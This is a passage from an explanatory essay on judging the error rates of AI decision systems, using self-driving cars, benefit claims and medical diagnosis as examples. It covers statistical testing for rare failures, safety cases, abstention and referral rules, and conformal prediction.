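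Their examples come from old image classifiers, but newer systems still do things that few people would. A passenger told CBS News that in May his Waymo sped up in a construction zone, despite the warning signs and the police in the distance. Construction signs are easy for people to see, so this was not a strange error in the strict sense. The company's totals include such behaviour on surface streets if it leads to an injury crash in which the Waymo hits something or is hit. They cannot include strange errors in situations the cars have not yet been in, which is a reason to apply a good record to new conditions only gradually.

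Rathkopf and Heinrichs also worry that nobody may be fully responsible when a strange error injures a patient, because engineers cannot foresee the details of such errors. They suggest compensating patients whether or not anyone is found to be at fault, though they would still hold developers responsible for careless testing or for hiding the risk from patients.

### The same mistake for everyone

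The three Waymos that entered the same closed construction zone all made the same mistake. Human drivers make such mistakes too, but one driver's confusion does not cause thousands of others to make the same one. At a given error rate, shared mistakes do not change the expected number of errors, but they can determine whether a person who is wrongly judged by one system can get a different decision elsewhere.

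Suppose 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to five lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. If the lenders' errors are independent, only about one of the 100,000 gets no loan. If all five use the same model and it makes the same errors each time, 10,000 people get no loan. The lenders wrongly refuse 50,000 applications in both cases, so comparing error rates would not reveal the difference. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, drawing on work by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, note that the government is often the only body that can make a decision. Someone wrongly refused by a benefits agency, for example, has no other agency to apply to.

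One advantage of a shared flaw is that a single correction can reach everybody. Waymo can update its whole fleet, but nobody can retrain every human driver. If the correction fails, however, it fails across the whole fleet, as may have happened with the school buses. People can also share a flaw without any AI, for example when five loan officers rely on the same mistaken credit file. The lending example is therefore an argument against too many institutions depending on one model. They could reduce that dependence by using different models, or give refused applicants a second decision, which helps only if it does not share the first one's flaw.

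### Fewer errors overall, more for some

A system can make fewer errors than people overall but more errors for one group. For example, an agency's caseworkers might misjudge 5% of claims in every group, while a new system misjudges 2% of claims from 90% of claimants and 12% from the other 10%. The system's overall error rate would be 3% (0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12%), so it would make 2,000 fewer errors than the caseworkers over 100,000 claims. But errors in the smaller group would rise from 500 to 1,200, and the lower total is a poor reason to give that group's members for more than doubling their risk.

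Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a healthcare system, studied by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, that used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients cost less than equally ill patients of other races, partly because of disparities in the care they received, so the algorithm underestimated how much they would benefit. Predicting health instead of cost could correct this, but only if the healthcare system wanted to help the sickest patients. If its aim was to save money, the algorithm may have been working as intended.

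Caseworkers and doctors can be biased too, so a system's unequal errors are not enough reason to prefer a human. But they do make it necessary to report figures for each group separately. Waymo reports that its cars had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so the cars do not protect passengers by putting any of these groups at greater risk. Separate figures for children, which Waymo's data lack, would be useful given the failures around school buses.

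### Reasons and somebody to answer for the decision

Even if a system made fewer errors for every group, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan would still ask whether the institution has the right to use it. They answer the common defense of automation that human minds are opaque too by arguing that automated systems should be compared with bureaucracies, not minds. Institutions require officials to follow set procedures, give reasons and hear challenges because individual officials are biased and hard to understand. An agency that replaces its officials with a model may lose those protections.

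Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a system that decided whether ill people qualified for a carer paid by the state. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded that a man had none, because he was an amputee. A caseworker with discretion could have seen that this answer defeated the purpose of the question, but the software had no way to take the amputation into account. They acknowledge that ordinary hand-written software causes such problems too. This part of their case therefore applies to automated decisions generally, including those made by a perfectly accurate model of the official rules.

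Learned systems can make some reasons clearer, because an agency that trains a model has to state what it wants to predict, while officials who write rules by hand may never explain their priorities. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan cite research on American housing authorities that put veterans ahead of households with especially high rents without making clear why. But an explicit target can leave out things that matter, such as need or special circumstances, and accurately predicting the wrong target does not justify a refusal.

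An agency could automate decisions and still tell each claimant which facts led to a refusal, let her correct them, and name an official who must answer for the result. If those arrangements work, they meet much of the objection. If they don't, a lower error rate only partly makes up for this. Still, at the agency with error rates of 3% and 2%, keeping the caseworkers means 10,000 more misjudged claims, and a good explanation may not console a claimant who wrongly loses her rent money. In practice, an agency may not face such a sharp choice between accuracy and these protections, because hearing from claimants is also one way it finds its errors.

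### Driving and the refusal of benefits

On the surface streets where Waymo has a long record, the comparison with human drivers nearly settles whether its cars should be allowed to drive. Both meet the same traffic, and outsiders can check most of the crash data. Pedestrians don't need a car to explain its decisions as long as it doesn't hit them. Someone is also accountable if it does, since Denver's transport department told Westword that Waymo would be liable for any crash its car caused. Anyone who would remove the cars because they are certain to injure people has to accept that the human drivers who replace them will probably injure more.

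Refusing a benefit is different because the agency learns of only some of its wrongful refusals, and the claimant cannot take her claim elsewhere. She is also entitled to know why she was refused and to reply. A system that makes fewer errors than caseworkers might still be suitable for approving claims automatically if a caseworker decides every case the system would refuse. Its wrongful approvals would cost the agency money, but no honest claimant would lose her income before a person had judged her case.

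## What testing can prove about rare errors

A limit on errors protects people only if somebody can show that a system stays within it, preferably before the system starts making decisions. According to Premise 4, nothing around a system can adequately prevent, bound or repair its unacceptable errors. The most direct way to bound them is to test the system on cases with known answers and count its mistakes. This is practical if the limit is one error in several thousand decisions, but infeasible for the far lower error rates required in aviation.

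### Three divided by the error rate

Suppose the benefits agency wants to show that its system misjudges fewer than one claim in 10,000. It draws n claims at random, establishes the correct decision for each, and finds that the system gets them all right. A system that errs with probability p would do this by luck with probability (1 − p)^n. The agency therefore makes n large enough that a system at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing:

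(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The agency therefore needs about

n = 3 ÷ p

correct cases in a row. That means 30,000 cases for a limit of one in 10,000, and 3 billion for one in a billion. For 99% confidence instead of 95%, the 3 becomes 4.6.

By the same rule, if the eye-screening program IDx-DR had made no mistakes on its 819 trial patients, the trial would have shown only that its error rate was below about one in 270. Only cases where a particular error is possible count towards the total. A random sample of 30,000 claims contains about 300 frauds, so a perfect score would show only that the system misses fewer than 1% of frauds. The agency could add more known frauds to the test, but a hospital may struggle to find 30,000 patients with a rare disease.

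The 95% confidence means that a system with an error rate at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that a system that passed has a 95% chance of being good. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that these two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings. Suppose 200 companies submit systems, of which ten almost never err and 190 have error rates just above the limit. All ten good systems will probably pass, but so will nine or ten of the others, so about half of the systems that pass should have failed.

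### After the first mistake

If the system makes one mistake, the agency needs a longer test. It now has to make the chance of at most one error small, so the condition becomes

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05,

which takes about 4.74 ÷ p cases. For a limit of one in 10,000, the requirement grows like this:

| Errors in the test | Cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
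| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

The agency has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans for 30,000 cases, sees one error and then extends the test to 47,400, a system at the limit gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

A short test is also more likely to fail a good system. A system that errs once in 20,000 cases has half the error rate the agency allows, but it has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 cases and failing. If the agency runs 170,000 cases and allows ten errors, the same system has about a 75% chance of passing. A company with a good product should therefore want the longer test, if it can afford one.

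### A flight computer and a decision a day

Butler and Finelli worked out how long engineers would need to test software that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just meets this target runs for an average of 10^10 hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Running 10,000 copies at once reduces the average wait to 114 years, although they note that testers can rarely afford more than ten. To show with 95% confidence that the software meets the target, the 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure.

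They also describe an exception for systems that receive few inputs. Flight-control software handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so to meet the target it can fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion. A system that receives one input a day handles less than half an input in ten hours, on average, so it can meet the same target per hour even if it fails on one input in about 420 million. If a test takes 0.1 seconds per input, the average wait for a failure falls to 1.32 years.

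Butler and Finelli do not think this helps with flight control, because nobody can slow down the inputs an aircraft needs. They add that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that somebody has to check each answer. But many medical and administrative systems make one decision per person, and testers can run old cases through them much faster than new ones arrive. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also suggests that enough testing may be feasible for systems other than cars, if engineers can automate the tests or simulate the surroundings realistically.

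The benefits agency's system could process 30,000 test claims in 50 minutes, at 0.1 seconds each. Caseworkers would need 15,000 hours to find the correct answers, at half an hour per claim. That is roughly as long as the agency would take to read one year's flags, and a large agency could manage it. Showing an error rate below one in a million would take 1.5 million hours of work and three years' worth of claims. In practice, testing can therefore support a limit of one in 10,000 here, which would still allow up to 100 misjudged claims a year.

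Software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England has to shut down the reactor if something goes wrong. Each occasion when it has to act is called a demand. Littlewood (2000) calculates in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 demands requires about 4,600 demands without a failure, and a rate below one in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Engineers ran a test on this scale on the Sizewell software after the regulator had licensed it.

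Littlewood cites a result about continuously running systems that he published with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993. If a system has run for t hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has only a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. One way to get this result is to treat every failure rate as equally plausible beforehand. The chance of surviving a further s hours is then t ÷ (t + s). To have a 95% chance of a year without failure, engineers would need to have already watched the system run for 19 years without failing.

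A system may have a very low error rate even if testing cannot prove it. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate before the system enters service, and cites airliners whose service records later confirmed the claims made for them. Aviation regulators accept flight software without statistical proof of its failure rate, so demanding such proof only from learned systems would be inconsistent, unless their lack of written requirements justifies the difference.

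### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

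Kalra and Paddock found that less severe outcomes are much easier to test. If no injuries were reported, 3.9 million miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate, and 100 cars could cover that in two months. But showing that the cars are better takes much longer than showing that they are no worse. If the cars cause 20% fewer deaths per mile, a study would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they cause 5% fewer, it would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting the cars on sale.

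Waymo has since covered 271.3 million driverless miles, mostly by carrying passengers, but its cars have been involved in three fatal collisions. Regardless of fault, three deaths raise the required distance to about 710 million miles. The company also collected its evidence about injuries after its cars were on public roads.

### When 30,000 correct answers prove less

The zero-failure rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle in use. Suppose the agency tests only claims filed online, but 5% of its claims arrive on paper. If the system misjudges 2% of the paper claims, its overall error rate is at least one in 1,000, ten times the limit, and testing online claims alone would never reveal this. Littlewood warns that one cannot predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Even a representative test goes out of date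 when the cases change, a problem called distribution shift.

The calculation also assumes that the testers know the right answers. If the caseworkers who decide the 30,000 test claims are wrong about 1% of them, a perfect system will disagree with them about 300 times. The agency would have to investigate every disagreement before it could count the system's errors. A system trained on the same caseworkers' decisions may also repeat their mistakes, which the agency would then count as right answers.

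Sometimes a system's own action makes it hard to tell whether the action was a mistake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can override a self-driving car's plan and make it brake. If the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, engineers can't tell from the outcome alone whether braking was necessary. They have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, usually in a simulation, and the result depends on how the simulation models other drivers.

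Salako and Muhammad also study what happens when the records show that the software failed but not how. In an invented example, the monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions. If all four were needless interventions, the zero-failure rule puts the rate of missed dangers below about one in 16,700. If all four were missed dangers, the rule no longer applies, and engineers could claim only a rate below about one in 5,500. The study finds that using such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when engineers make cautious assumptions about the missing details.

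Similar test cases provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If a test contains 30,000 camera images but only 300 different pedestrians, with 100 nearly identical images of each, the software will tend to get all 100 right or all 100 wrong. If it always does, a perfect score is equivalent to passing only 300 independent cases, which shows an error rate below 1%. Salako and Muhammad accept that a car's successive decisions are at best approximately independent, and suggest checking how much a conclusion changes if they are not.

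A test result applies only to the version tested. Littlewood points out that there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do, so the cautious course is to treat a changed program as new and start counting again from zero. If the agency's supplier updates the model every month, the agency can collect at most a month of evidence on each version while it is in use, or about 83,000 claims at a million a year. Even if caseworkers checked every one and found no mistakes, the agency could conclude only that the error rate was below about one in 28,000.

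Repairs also improve reliability less than one might expect from their number. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these faults barely improves reliability, and the repair might introduce a new fault that causes a failure every week. If developers retrain a learned system on the cases it failed and then run the same test again, a perfect score may show only that the system has memorized the answers.

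### Adding what engineers already know

The zero-failure rule assumes no prior knowledge of the system. Engineers often have some, for example because they have built similar systems or thoroughly checked a simple emergency brake. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge with test results. The usual method requires a probability for every possible error rate, and few people could justify those probabilities. When failures are rare or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on these made-up numbers.

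Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. She states only how confident she is, before the test, that the system meets a strict engineering target. The method then uses whichever set of prior probabilities fits this statement and gives the least favourable result.

Suppose the limit p is one in 10,000 and the target ε is one in 100,000. In the worst case, a system that meets the target errs at exactly ε, and one that breaks the limit errs only just above p. Each correct case then multiplies the odds in the system's favour by

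(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − p).

Confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts at 90% therefore needs enough correct cases to roughly double the odds to reach 95%.

| Confidence that the system meets the target, before the test | Correct cases needed to be 95% confident of the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The reduction in testing could be larger for driverless cars. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a developer might aim for a car 100 times safer than the average human driver. If she is already 90% confident that she has achieved this, about 69 million miles without a death would make her 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The simple rule would require 275 million miles.

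But the method punishes overconfidence severely. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the simple rule would ask for only 435 million. The assessor said that the car was probably extremely safe. The least favourable reading of this is that it was either so safe that a death was almost impossible or not safe enough, and after a death the second explanation looks far more likely. (The figure of 1.6 billion assumes that no car could have a rate below one death in 10^15 miles, a floor that Zhao and colleagues give as an illustration.)

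The method's result is only as reliable as the 90% it starts from. For a conventional safety device, an assessor can check what share of similar devices that passed the same checks later proved sound. Zhao and colleagues expect this sort of evidence to come mainly from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a stop, because engineers cannot yet prove that the learned parts are correct. A new language model has no comparable history, and its developer has an interest in sounding confident. An agency that cannot defend its starting figure should use the zero-failure rule.

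Salako and Muhammad describe recent extensions of the method. One lets engineers reuse some evidence from an earlier version of a car if they can justify their assumptions about how the change affected safety. Another starts with a small deployment and expands it as the cars build up a record of safe driving. The first users still face a poorly measured risk, but the small deployment exposes fewer people to it.

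### Proofs about neural networks

In testing, engineers check a system on examples, while in formal verification they try to prove something about every possible input of a given kind. For a neural network that classifies images, they typically start with one image and define a small region around it, such as all the images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount. A program then either proves that the network gives every image in the region the same label or finds one that gets a different label. Such a proof covers more images than anyone could test, and it would rule out the kind of error in which a classifier labeled an altered image of a panda as a gibbon.

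A proof that the label stays the same does not show that the label is right. It is easy to prove that the clinic's rule diagnoses illness B for all blood readings between 1.1 and 1.3, so small instrument errors around 1.2 do not change the diagnosis. But about 40% of patients with a reading of 1.2 have illness A, and the rule misdiagnoses them.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) identifies network size as another obstacle to verification. Some methods can handle only networks with few neurons, and others allow only a few parts of the input to vary. The paper notes that verification already struggled with a few thousand lines of ordinary code, while modern networks have millions or billions of neurons. Methods may have improved since then, but faster computers would not remove the need to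 specify what the network should do.

Writing the requirement is often the hardest part. Nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian, and if somebody could, engineers would have less need for a learned system. A written requirement can also be wrong. A programmer could have proved that Robodebt's software averaged annual income exactly as its designers specified, and the debts would still have been unlawful. Littlewood adds that proofs can contain errors, and that engineers who discovered an error in a proof would know nothing about the program's true failure rate.

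Verification works better on a small program that limits what the model can do than on the model itself. Pharmacists can state the highest safe dose of a drug, and engineers can then prove that prescribing software never issues a larger dose, whatever the model recommends, although the model may still choose the wrong drug.

Engineers can also measure how often small changes to an input cause errors, instead of trying to prove that they never do. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* that every practical use means accepting some risk, so engineers need to know what share of inputs cause errors, rather than whether any do. They estimate this share for each region of possible inputs and weight it by how often that region occurs in use. Suppose a classifier errs once in 10,000 cases on 99%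 of its inputs and once in 100 on the rest. Its overall error rate is about one in 5,000, and about half its errors come from the rare 1%. This shows an engineer where to collect more data, but the estimate is still statistical and depends on a good description of how people will use the system.

### Making the whole case

Since no single kind of evidence is enough for the hardest uses, engineers often combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Dong and colleagues build theirs from claims, arguments and evidence. They start with a safety target for the whole system, identify the ways it could cause harm, and work out how reliable each part must be. They then have to explain why the test results and other evidence show that the learned part is reliable enough.

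The benefits agency might argue that its system misjudges fewer than one claim in 10,000, with 30,000 correct decisions as its main evidence. A critic could object that the test left out paper forms, that the caseworkers' answers were unreliable, or that the supplier had changed the model since the test. Salako and Muhammad point to an approach called Assurance 2.0, which makes such objections, known as defeaters, an explicit part of the argument. The agency would then have to answer each objection or weaken its conclusion.

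Industry standards increasingly call for arguments of this kind. Salako and Muhammad list two for vehicles that use AI or drive themselves. ISO/PAS 8800 guides developers in arguing that an AI component is safe, and UL 4600 is a framework outsiders can use to examine the evidence behind a developer's claims. Developers still need evidence about rare errors under either standard, because a well-organised argument can rest on a test too small to measure them, such as one of 800 patients.

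A safety case that depends on more claims can also fail in more ways. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of four independent claims, she can be only about 81% confident that all four are true. The claims usually aren't independent, and Littlewood considers this one of the main difficulties. For example, an assessor who has seen a system pass a long test may not know how much more confident she should be when a separate analysis of the code also finds no errors.

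At Sizewell B, experts had to make that judgement from evidence about how the programmers had worked, a very large automated analysis of the code, and extensive testing. The tests did not represent real emergencies well enough to support a direct statistical claim. The original requirement was a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands, but the experts concluded that the evidence supported only one in 1,000. Engineers then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant, which also had a much simpler, hard-wired backup system, and found that one in 1,000 was good enough.

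## Withholding a decision when the system is unsure

A system that is wrong too often to decide every case may still be accurate enough to decide some. The clinic's best possible rule for telling illness A from illness B misdiagnoses 15.9% of patients, but if the clinic sends patients with readings near the cut-off to a doctor, the rule will be right more often about the rest. Researchers call this abstention. It partly answers premise 4, because it prevents some errors without improving the model.

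Doctronic's prescription system in Utah abstains by escalating requests to a physician. Physicians disagreed with 9% of the renewals it recommended in its first five months. If it had recommended renewal every time, they would have disagreed with about 26%. The lower rate required physicians to handle more than a quarter of the requests.

### When a referral costs less than a guess

C. Chow published a rule for choosing which cases to refer in 1970. Let an error cost 1 and a referral cost c. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving that answer costs 1 − p on average. A referral is cheaper when 1 − p is more than c, so the system should refer the case when

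p < 1 − c.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which c can vary from case to case. A clinic might need this if referrals cost more at night, when only one doctor is on duty. The cost should include the doctor's time, the patient's wait and the chance that the doctor will also be wrong.

Suppose the clinic sets c at 0.1, so the system refers every patient for whom neither illness reaches a probability of 90%. Out of 1,000 patients, it refers 521 and diagnoses 479, getting 18 of those diagnoses wrong. Counting each referral as a tenth of an error, the total is equivalent to about 70 errors. The total would be 159 if the system diagnosed everybody and 100 if it referred everybody.

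With only two possible answers, the system does not need exact probabilities. It only has to put each case on the correct side of the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, because both are above the 80% cut-off.

If one kind of error is worse than the other, the rule needs two cut-offs. Using the earlier costs (1 for a missed fraud, 9 for a wrongly stopped claim and 0.05 for a caseworker's review), the benefits agency should pay automatically when the probability p of fraud is below about 5%. Stopping a claim has an expected cost of 9 × (1 − p), which is less than the cost of a review only when p is above 99.4%. Caseworkers should review the claims in between, so the agency would automate most of its approvals and hardly any of its refusals.

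### Coverage and error

The share of cases that a system decides is its coverage. A stricter cut-off lowers coverage and, if the probabilities are any good, lowers the error rate on the cases the system keeps. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve. These are some points on the clinic's curve:

| Lowest probability at which the system decides | Coverage | Error rate on decided cases |
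|---|---|---|
| 50% (no referrals) | 100% | 15.9% |
| 70% | 80% | 9.7% |
| 80% | 67% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 48% | 3.7% |
| 95% | 33% | 2.1% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.5% |

An error rate of 0.5% might be acceptable where 15.9% was not, but the clinic's doctors would have to see nine patients in ten. Withholding more decisions reduces errors only by sending more patients to doctors, whereas a better test would reduce errors even if the doctors saw the same number of patients.

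Some institutions have a fixed number of staff and cannot assign a cost to a referral. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that minimise the cost of errors while keeping the share of referred cases below a set limit. If the clinic's doctors could see only 20% of patients, the system would have to decide the other 80% and would get nearly one in ten of them wrong.

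### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule gives the lowest cost only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification* calls impossible in practice. Suppose the clinic's system is overconfident and reports 90% when the true figure is 80%. If the clinic sets the cut-off at 90%, it expects the 3.7% error rate in the fourth row of the table but gets the 6.8% rate in the third. It may also mistake the lower number of referrals for an improvement.

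The clinic can check calibration on patients whose illness it later confirmed. For example, it can take 1,000 patients for whom the system reported a probability of about 90% and count the misdiagnoses. If the system is well calibrated, there should be about 100. If there are 200, the clinic can treat a reported 90% as 80% from then on. The cases with the highest reported probabilities are the hardest to check, because errors among them should be rare. To show that the system is wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 of them, the clinic would need 30,000 such cases without a mistake.

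Correcting the probabilities in this way usually leaves patients in the same order, from the clearest case to the least clear. The clinic can therefore see where it is on the risk-coverage curve, but the curve does not improve. A perfectly calibrated system could still be useless for choosing referrals. If it gave its diagnosis a probability of 84.1% for every patient, it would be right 84.1% of the time, but the clinic could not tell which patients to send to a doctor.

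### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to get a guarantee from probabilities that may be badly calibrated. The system returns a set of possible answers, and the method makes the set large enough to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, which has four steps:

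1. The developer sets aside n cases with known answers that the model never saw in training.
2. She gives each case a score, for example 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate she will accept. With n = 999 and α = 0.05, that is the 950th score.
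4. For each new case, the system scores every possible answer in the same way and returns all those that score no higher than the 950th score.

At the clinic, the 950th score would be about 0.78, so the set would contain every illness whose probability is at least 22%. For a patient with a reading of 2, illness B has a probability of 88% and is the only one in the set. For a patient with a reading of 1.2, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, so the set contains both illnesses. The clinic can accept the diagnosis when the set contains exactly one illness and refer the patient otherwise.

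The set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 95%, provided the new case comes from the same source as the 999 old ones. The score of its right answer is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the scores are ranked together. That score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950, and whenever it is, the set contains the right answer.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that every order of the 1,000 cases is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging population are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, emphasises that the method needs no assumptions about the model. But a bad model produces large sets. If its scores were random noise, the sets would be random collections of answers, large enough to include the correct one 95% of the time but useless.

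The 95% is also an average over all the calibration samples the developer might have drawn. With 999 cases, the true rate for the sample she drew will usually be between about 94% and 96%. With only 99 cases, it could easily be anywhere from 90% to 98%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes.

### How a 95% guarantee allows 7% of decisions to be wrong

The guarantee covers all patients, including those the clinic refers. A set that contains both illnesses cannot be wrong, so every failure occurs among the 69% of patients for whom the system gives a single diagnosis. The sets fail for 5% of all patients, so the system's error rate among the patients it diagnoses is 5 ÷ 69, or about 7%.

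In general, the error rate on decided cases can be as high as α divided by the coverage. The clinic would have to set α at about 2.8% to bring this rate below 5%, and the system would then decide only 56% of cases. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend measuring how often the sets are right for each set size, which would reveal the problem. A supplier who advertises "95% guaranteed" without doing this may mislead a hospital that looks only at the single diagnoses.

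### Limiting harm instead of counting misses

Sometimes the important quantity is something other than whether a set contains the right answer. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method so that a developer can limit the average of almost any measure of loss. At the clinic, a patient might count as 1 if the system gives a wrong diagnosis and as 0 if it gives the right one or refers the patient. The developer then raises the cut-off until

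(wrong diagnoses among the n held-out cases + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 cases and a limit of 2%, she can allow 19 wrong diagnoses. On average, the system will then misdiagnose at most 2% of all patients who come to the clinic, and it will decide about half of the cases.

The added 1 counts the next patient as a wrong diagnosis. For a limit of one in 10,000, the developer would therefore need at least 9,999 cases with no wrong diagnoses. This is fewer than the 30,000 cases the zero-failure rule requires, but it guarantees only that the error rate stays within the limit on average, while the zero-failure rule gives 95% confidence that it does.

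Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks polyps, growths that can become cancerous, in images of the gut. They set a limit of 10% on the average share of a polyp's pixels that the model missed, chose the cut-off on 1,000 images and checked it on 781 others. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual divisions must have gone over 10%. The choice of loss matters here too, because a model that traced nine polyps perfectly and missed the tenth completely would also meet the limit. The patient with the tenth polyp might prefer a model that missed the edges of all ten.

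The theorem requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. The clinic's measure qualifies because referring a patient can remove a wrong diagnosis but can't add one. The error rate among decided cases doesn't qualify, because if the system has decided ten cases and got one wrong, referring one of the correct ones raises the rate from 10% to about 11%. Driving has a similar problem because a car that brakes more readily will hit fewer pedestrians but may be struck from behind more often. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if the loss can rise with caution, its average can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever limit the developer chose.

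One repair, set out in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), assigns each setting the worst loss found at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but can make the system far more cautious than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning roughly that one more case barely changes the cut-off the method chooses. Developers could therefore use other losses if they can show that their procedure is stable. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies the idea to an AI agent's choice of actions, where greater caution does not always reduce the expected loss.

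### Who the average leaves out

A 95% guarantee across all patients can be met even when the rate for some groups is much lower. If the sets contain the right answer for only 80% of a group that makes up 10% of patients, the overall rate still reaches 95% as long as the rate for everyone else is 96.7%. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example of sets that are always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. They add that, in general, no method can guarantee the rate for each individual.

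The remedy is to run the four steps separately for each known group. At 1,000 cases each, ten groups need 10,000 cases. With fewer than 19 cases from a group, the method can meet a 95% guarantee only by returning every possible answer. The system would then refer every member of that group to a person, which spares them automated mistakes but makes them all wait.

The same thing can happen with rare answers. Only 1% of the benefits agency's claims are fraudulent, so a system that always returned "honest" would meet a 95% guarantee without catching any fraud. The agency can calibrate separately on fraudulent and honest claims. But to find 1,000 frauds in a random sample, it would have to investigate about 100,000 claims, which would take 50,000 hours at half an hour each. It could instead use frauds it has already caught, although these may be easier to recognise than the ones it missed.

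### New equipment and new patients

Exchangeability fails when the cases change. Suppose the clinic calibrates its sets and then buys the analyser that reads one unit higher. The sets now contain the right illness for only 87% of patients. The system also gives a single diagnosis to 72% of patients, up from 69%, and the error rate on these diagnoses rises from 7.3% to 18%. Because referrals fall, a manager who tracked only their number would think the system had improved.

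Some changes are easier to correct. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a model that diagnoses disease from MRI scans. Its developers calibrated it on equal numbers of infants and adults, but only 5% of its patients are infants. The developers can give each adult case more weight and each infant case less, so that the calibration sample matches the real mix of patients. This restores the guarantee if they know how the mix has changed and if a given scan still means the same thing. It also reduces precision, to about what 550 equally weighted cases would give if the sample has 1,000. Reweighting would not help with the new analyser, because a reading of 1.5 no longer means what it did.

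When the world changes gradually, developers can give recent cases more weight than old ones. Angelopoulos and Bates cite a theorem that bounds how much the guarantee weakens. Each old case has a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the world has changed since then, and the guaranteed rate falls by at most twice the weighted average of these numbers. If the average is 0.02, a 95% guarantee becomes 91%. Nobody knows these numbers exactly, so developers have to guess how fast things are changing and keep collecting new cases with confirmed answers.

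### Mistakes made with high confidence

A system that refers only cases with a low probability will never refer an error it makes with high confidence. Even at a cut-off of 99%, one in 200 of the clinic's diagnoses would be wrong. The image classifier that labelled a panda a gibbon with 99% confidence would have passed almost any cut-off. To catch such errors, the system needs a warning sign other than low probability.

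One reason to withhold a decision is that the case looks unlike earlier ones. Angelopoulos and Bates show how to flag unusual cases while wrongly flagging at most a chosen share of ordinary ones. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the method will catch any of the unusual cases.

Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that compares each new case with cases the network has already handled. It takes the features that the network computed for past cases, groups similar ones and draws a box around each group. Some boxes contain cases that the network got right, and others contain its mistakes. The monitor accepts a new decision if its features fall in a box of correct cases and rejects it if they fall in a box of mistakes. They also want a guarantee about how many cases the monitor can handle, because a monitor that rejected everything would make any network safe. They leave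 a guarantee covering both safety and the number of cases handled to future work.

### Correctors trained on past mistakes

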